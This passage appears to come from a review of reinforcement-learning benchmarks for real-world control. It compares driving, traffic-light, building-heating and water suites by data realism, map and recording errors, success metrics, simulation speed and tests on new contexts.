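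Recorded scenes also contain errors and omissions that designers of artificial tasks can avoid:

- When the simulator simply replays the human drivers, 4.9% of them "collide".
- About 3% of the vehicles appear to drive through a solid road edge, because the map is wrong.
- Waymo's cars couldn't record vehicles that were hidden from them. An agent may therefore have to stop in the middle of an apparently empty motorway, because the queue that stopped the real driver is missing.
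- The recordings often don't show all the traffic lights at a junction, so Vinitsky and colleagues left out scenes with traffic lights altogether.

Nocturne's agents had memory and a restricted view, but they were not compared with agents that could see everything. Its successor, *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues, 2024), makes that comparison easier. Researchers can choose between a view of everything within a set distance, a simulated laser scanner and a narrower view like a person's, while keeping the rest of the task the same.

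GPUDrive can simulate more than a million steps per second and supports Waymo's full set of 103,354 scenes. Its agents reached 95% of their goals, but only on 1,000 scenes that they had trained on. This figure cannot be compared with Nocturne's 71.7%, which comes from new scenes and a stricter definition of success. An agent in GPUDrive only has to get close enough to its destination, at any speed and facing any direction.

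About 2% of the goals in GPUDrive are impossible to reach because of mistakes in the map. Kazemkhani and colleagues replay the human driving for vehicles they identify as having such a goal, but they estimate that mislabelled roads still limit the success rate to about 98%. They also suggest putting their trained agents, which drive very aggressively, in the surrounding traffic to test whether a driving policy copes with unfamiliar behaviour.

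### Which suites use real-world contexts?

In their table of eleven properties, Jayawardana and colleagues give Nocturne and MetaDrive no mark for data-driven contexts, which they define as contexts from the real world. By that definition, both entries are wrong. All of Nocturne's scenes come from recordings. MetaDrive deserves at least a partial mark because it includes a standard set of recorded scenes as well as its generated roads.

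With these corrections, IntersectionZoo would still have the most full marks, but its use of real-world contexts would no longer set it apart from other driving benchmarks. Its contexts are more clearly tied to particular places, so a researcher can compare one city with another, whereas Nocturne mixes scenes from many cities.

RESCO, a benchmark for controlling traffic lights, is the only suite besides IntersectionZoo with a full mark for data-driven contexts, but it gets partial marks for in-distribution and out-of-distribution testing and none for letting researchers supply their own contexts. Real data from a few places doesn't show how well a controller would work elsewhere. In the earlier study of traffic lights, IPPO did well at one real intersection in Ingolstadt but came last across Salt Lake City.

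### What realism costs

Building a realistic benchmark takes specialist knowledge. Jayawardana and colleagues consulted staff at Utah's transport department, and Taboga and colleagues relied on engineering standards for buildings. Interpreting the scores also takes some expertise. Few people outside the field would know whether a 3% cut in emissions is close to the best possible result, and none of these suites provides a known optimum.

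The cost in speed depends on the simulator more than on the application. These are approximate figures from different computers, so they show only the general scale:

| Simulation | Speed |
|---|---|
| GPUDrive | Over 1,000,000 steps per second, counting each vehicle separately |
| House in Building2Building | 48,000 steps per second |
| Medium-sized office in Building2Building | 2,400 steps per second |
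| Nocturne | Over 2,000 steps per second |
| MetaDrive, with ten other vehicles | 300 steps per second |
| IntersectionZoo, including training | 60 steps per second, each with many vehicles |
| Water network in Gym4ReaL | 73 seconds per episode |

At 73 seconds each, 10,000 episodes of the water task would take more than eight days. An IntersectionZoo run takes about 24 hours, so training five methods four times in two cities would take 40 days on one machine. Such long runs encourage researchers to use few repeats, which makes the results less reliable. GPUDrive saves much of this time by leaving things out. For example, it has no camera images and doesn't represent lanes, so researchers can't easily reward an agent for staying in one.

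Realistic contexts differ in many features at once. Building2Building makes it easiest to trace a failure to one of them, because its protocols separate four kinds of change and every building has known properties. Researchers could compare the houses where the general agent failed with the others, then change one suspected property at a time. In Nocturne, they can sort scenes by how many paths cross, but they can't add a car to a recorded scene and know how the real drivers would have responded.

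Finally, most of these suites cover a single application. A method that adapts well to new houses may have no advantage at a road junction, where other drivers react within seconds. Gym4ReaL covers more applications but offers fewer kinds of change within each. Researchers who want to show that a learning method is broadly useful would need several of these benchmarks, but someone who wants to control the heating in Québec's houses could reasonably start with one.

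| Suite | Basis in real data | Control of contexts | Does missing information matter? | Published test on new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntersectionZoo | Roads, traffic and weather | Precise | Probably, but not measured | Held-out combinations and a new city, but not the main results |
| Building2Building | Climate, and housing statistics for Québec | Precise | Yes, facts about the house help | 100 houses and 20 other buildings |
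| Gym4ReaL | Varies by task | Adjustable, with specialist knowledge | Probably in several tasks | Mostly new conditions in the same system |
| MetaDrive | Some recorded scenes | Precise for generated roads | Not measured | Generated and recorded scenes |
| Nocturne | Recorded scenes | Choice of scenes | Probably, but not measured | 200 recorded scenes |
| GPUDrive | Recorded scenes | Choice of scenes and sensors | Easy to test, but not measured | None, the 95% is for training scenes |
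| RESCO | Full mark from Jayawardana and colleagues | No mark | No mark for hidden context | Partial marks for both kinds of test |
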